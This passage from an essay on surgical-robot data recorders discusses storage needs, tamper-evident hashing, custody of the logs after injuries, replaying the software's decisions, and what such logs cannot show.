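Storage is not a serious obstacle. Three readings from each of the arm's six joints, at four bytes per reading, come to about 130 megabytes an hour. Compressed video would add a few gigabytes. ImitateCholec already combines about 20 hours of video from several cameras with records of the robot's movements, all from a research version of the da Vinci.

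Fiazza and Fiorini specify what the log should establish but not who should keep it, which is harder to decide. The manufacturer understands the data best, but it may be a defendant, and so may the hospital and the surgeon. The hospital could store the log while an independent body keeps its *hash*, a short code calculated from the contents when the operation ends. If anyone later altered the log, its hash would no longer match the stored one. After a serious injury, an independent investigator could take custody of the log, as government investigators do with flight recorders after an air accident. The log should also be kept for longer than the six-month minimum set by EU law.

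Investigators could run the decision again if they had the original inputs, the same version of the software and any random values it used, since different values could produce a different movement. They could then edit the image or the instruction and see whether the plan changed. This would test a stated reason on the same cut that injured the patient.

A recorder would still leave gaps. It could show that a warning was on the surgeon's screen for two seconds, but not that she noticed it. It would store the software's estimate of where the tumour was, but investigators would need the removed tissue or a later scan to find its actual location.
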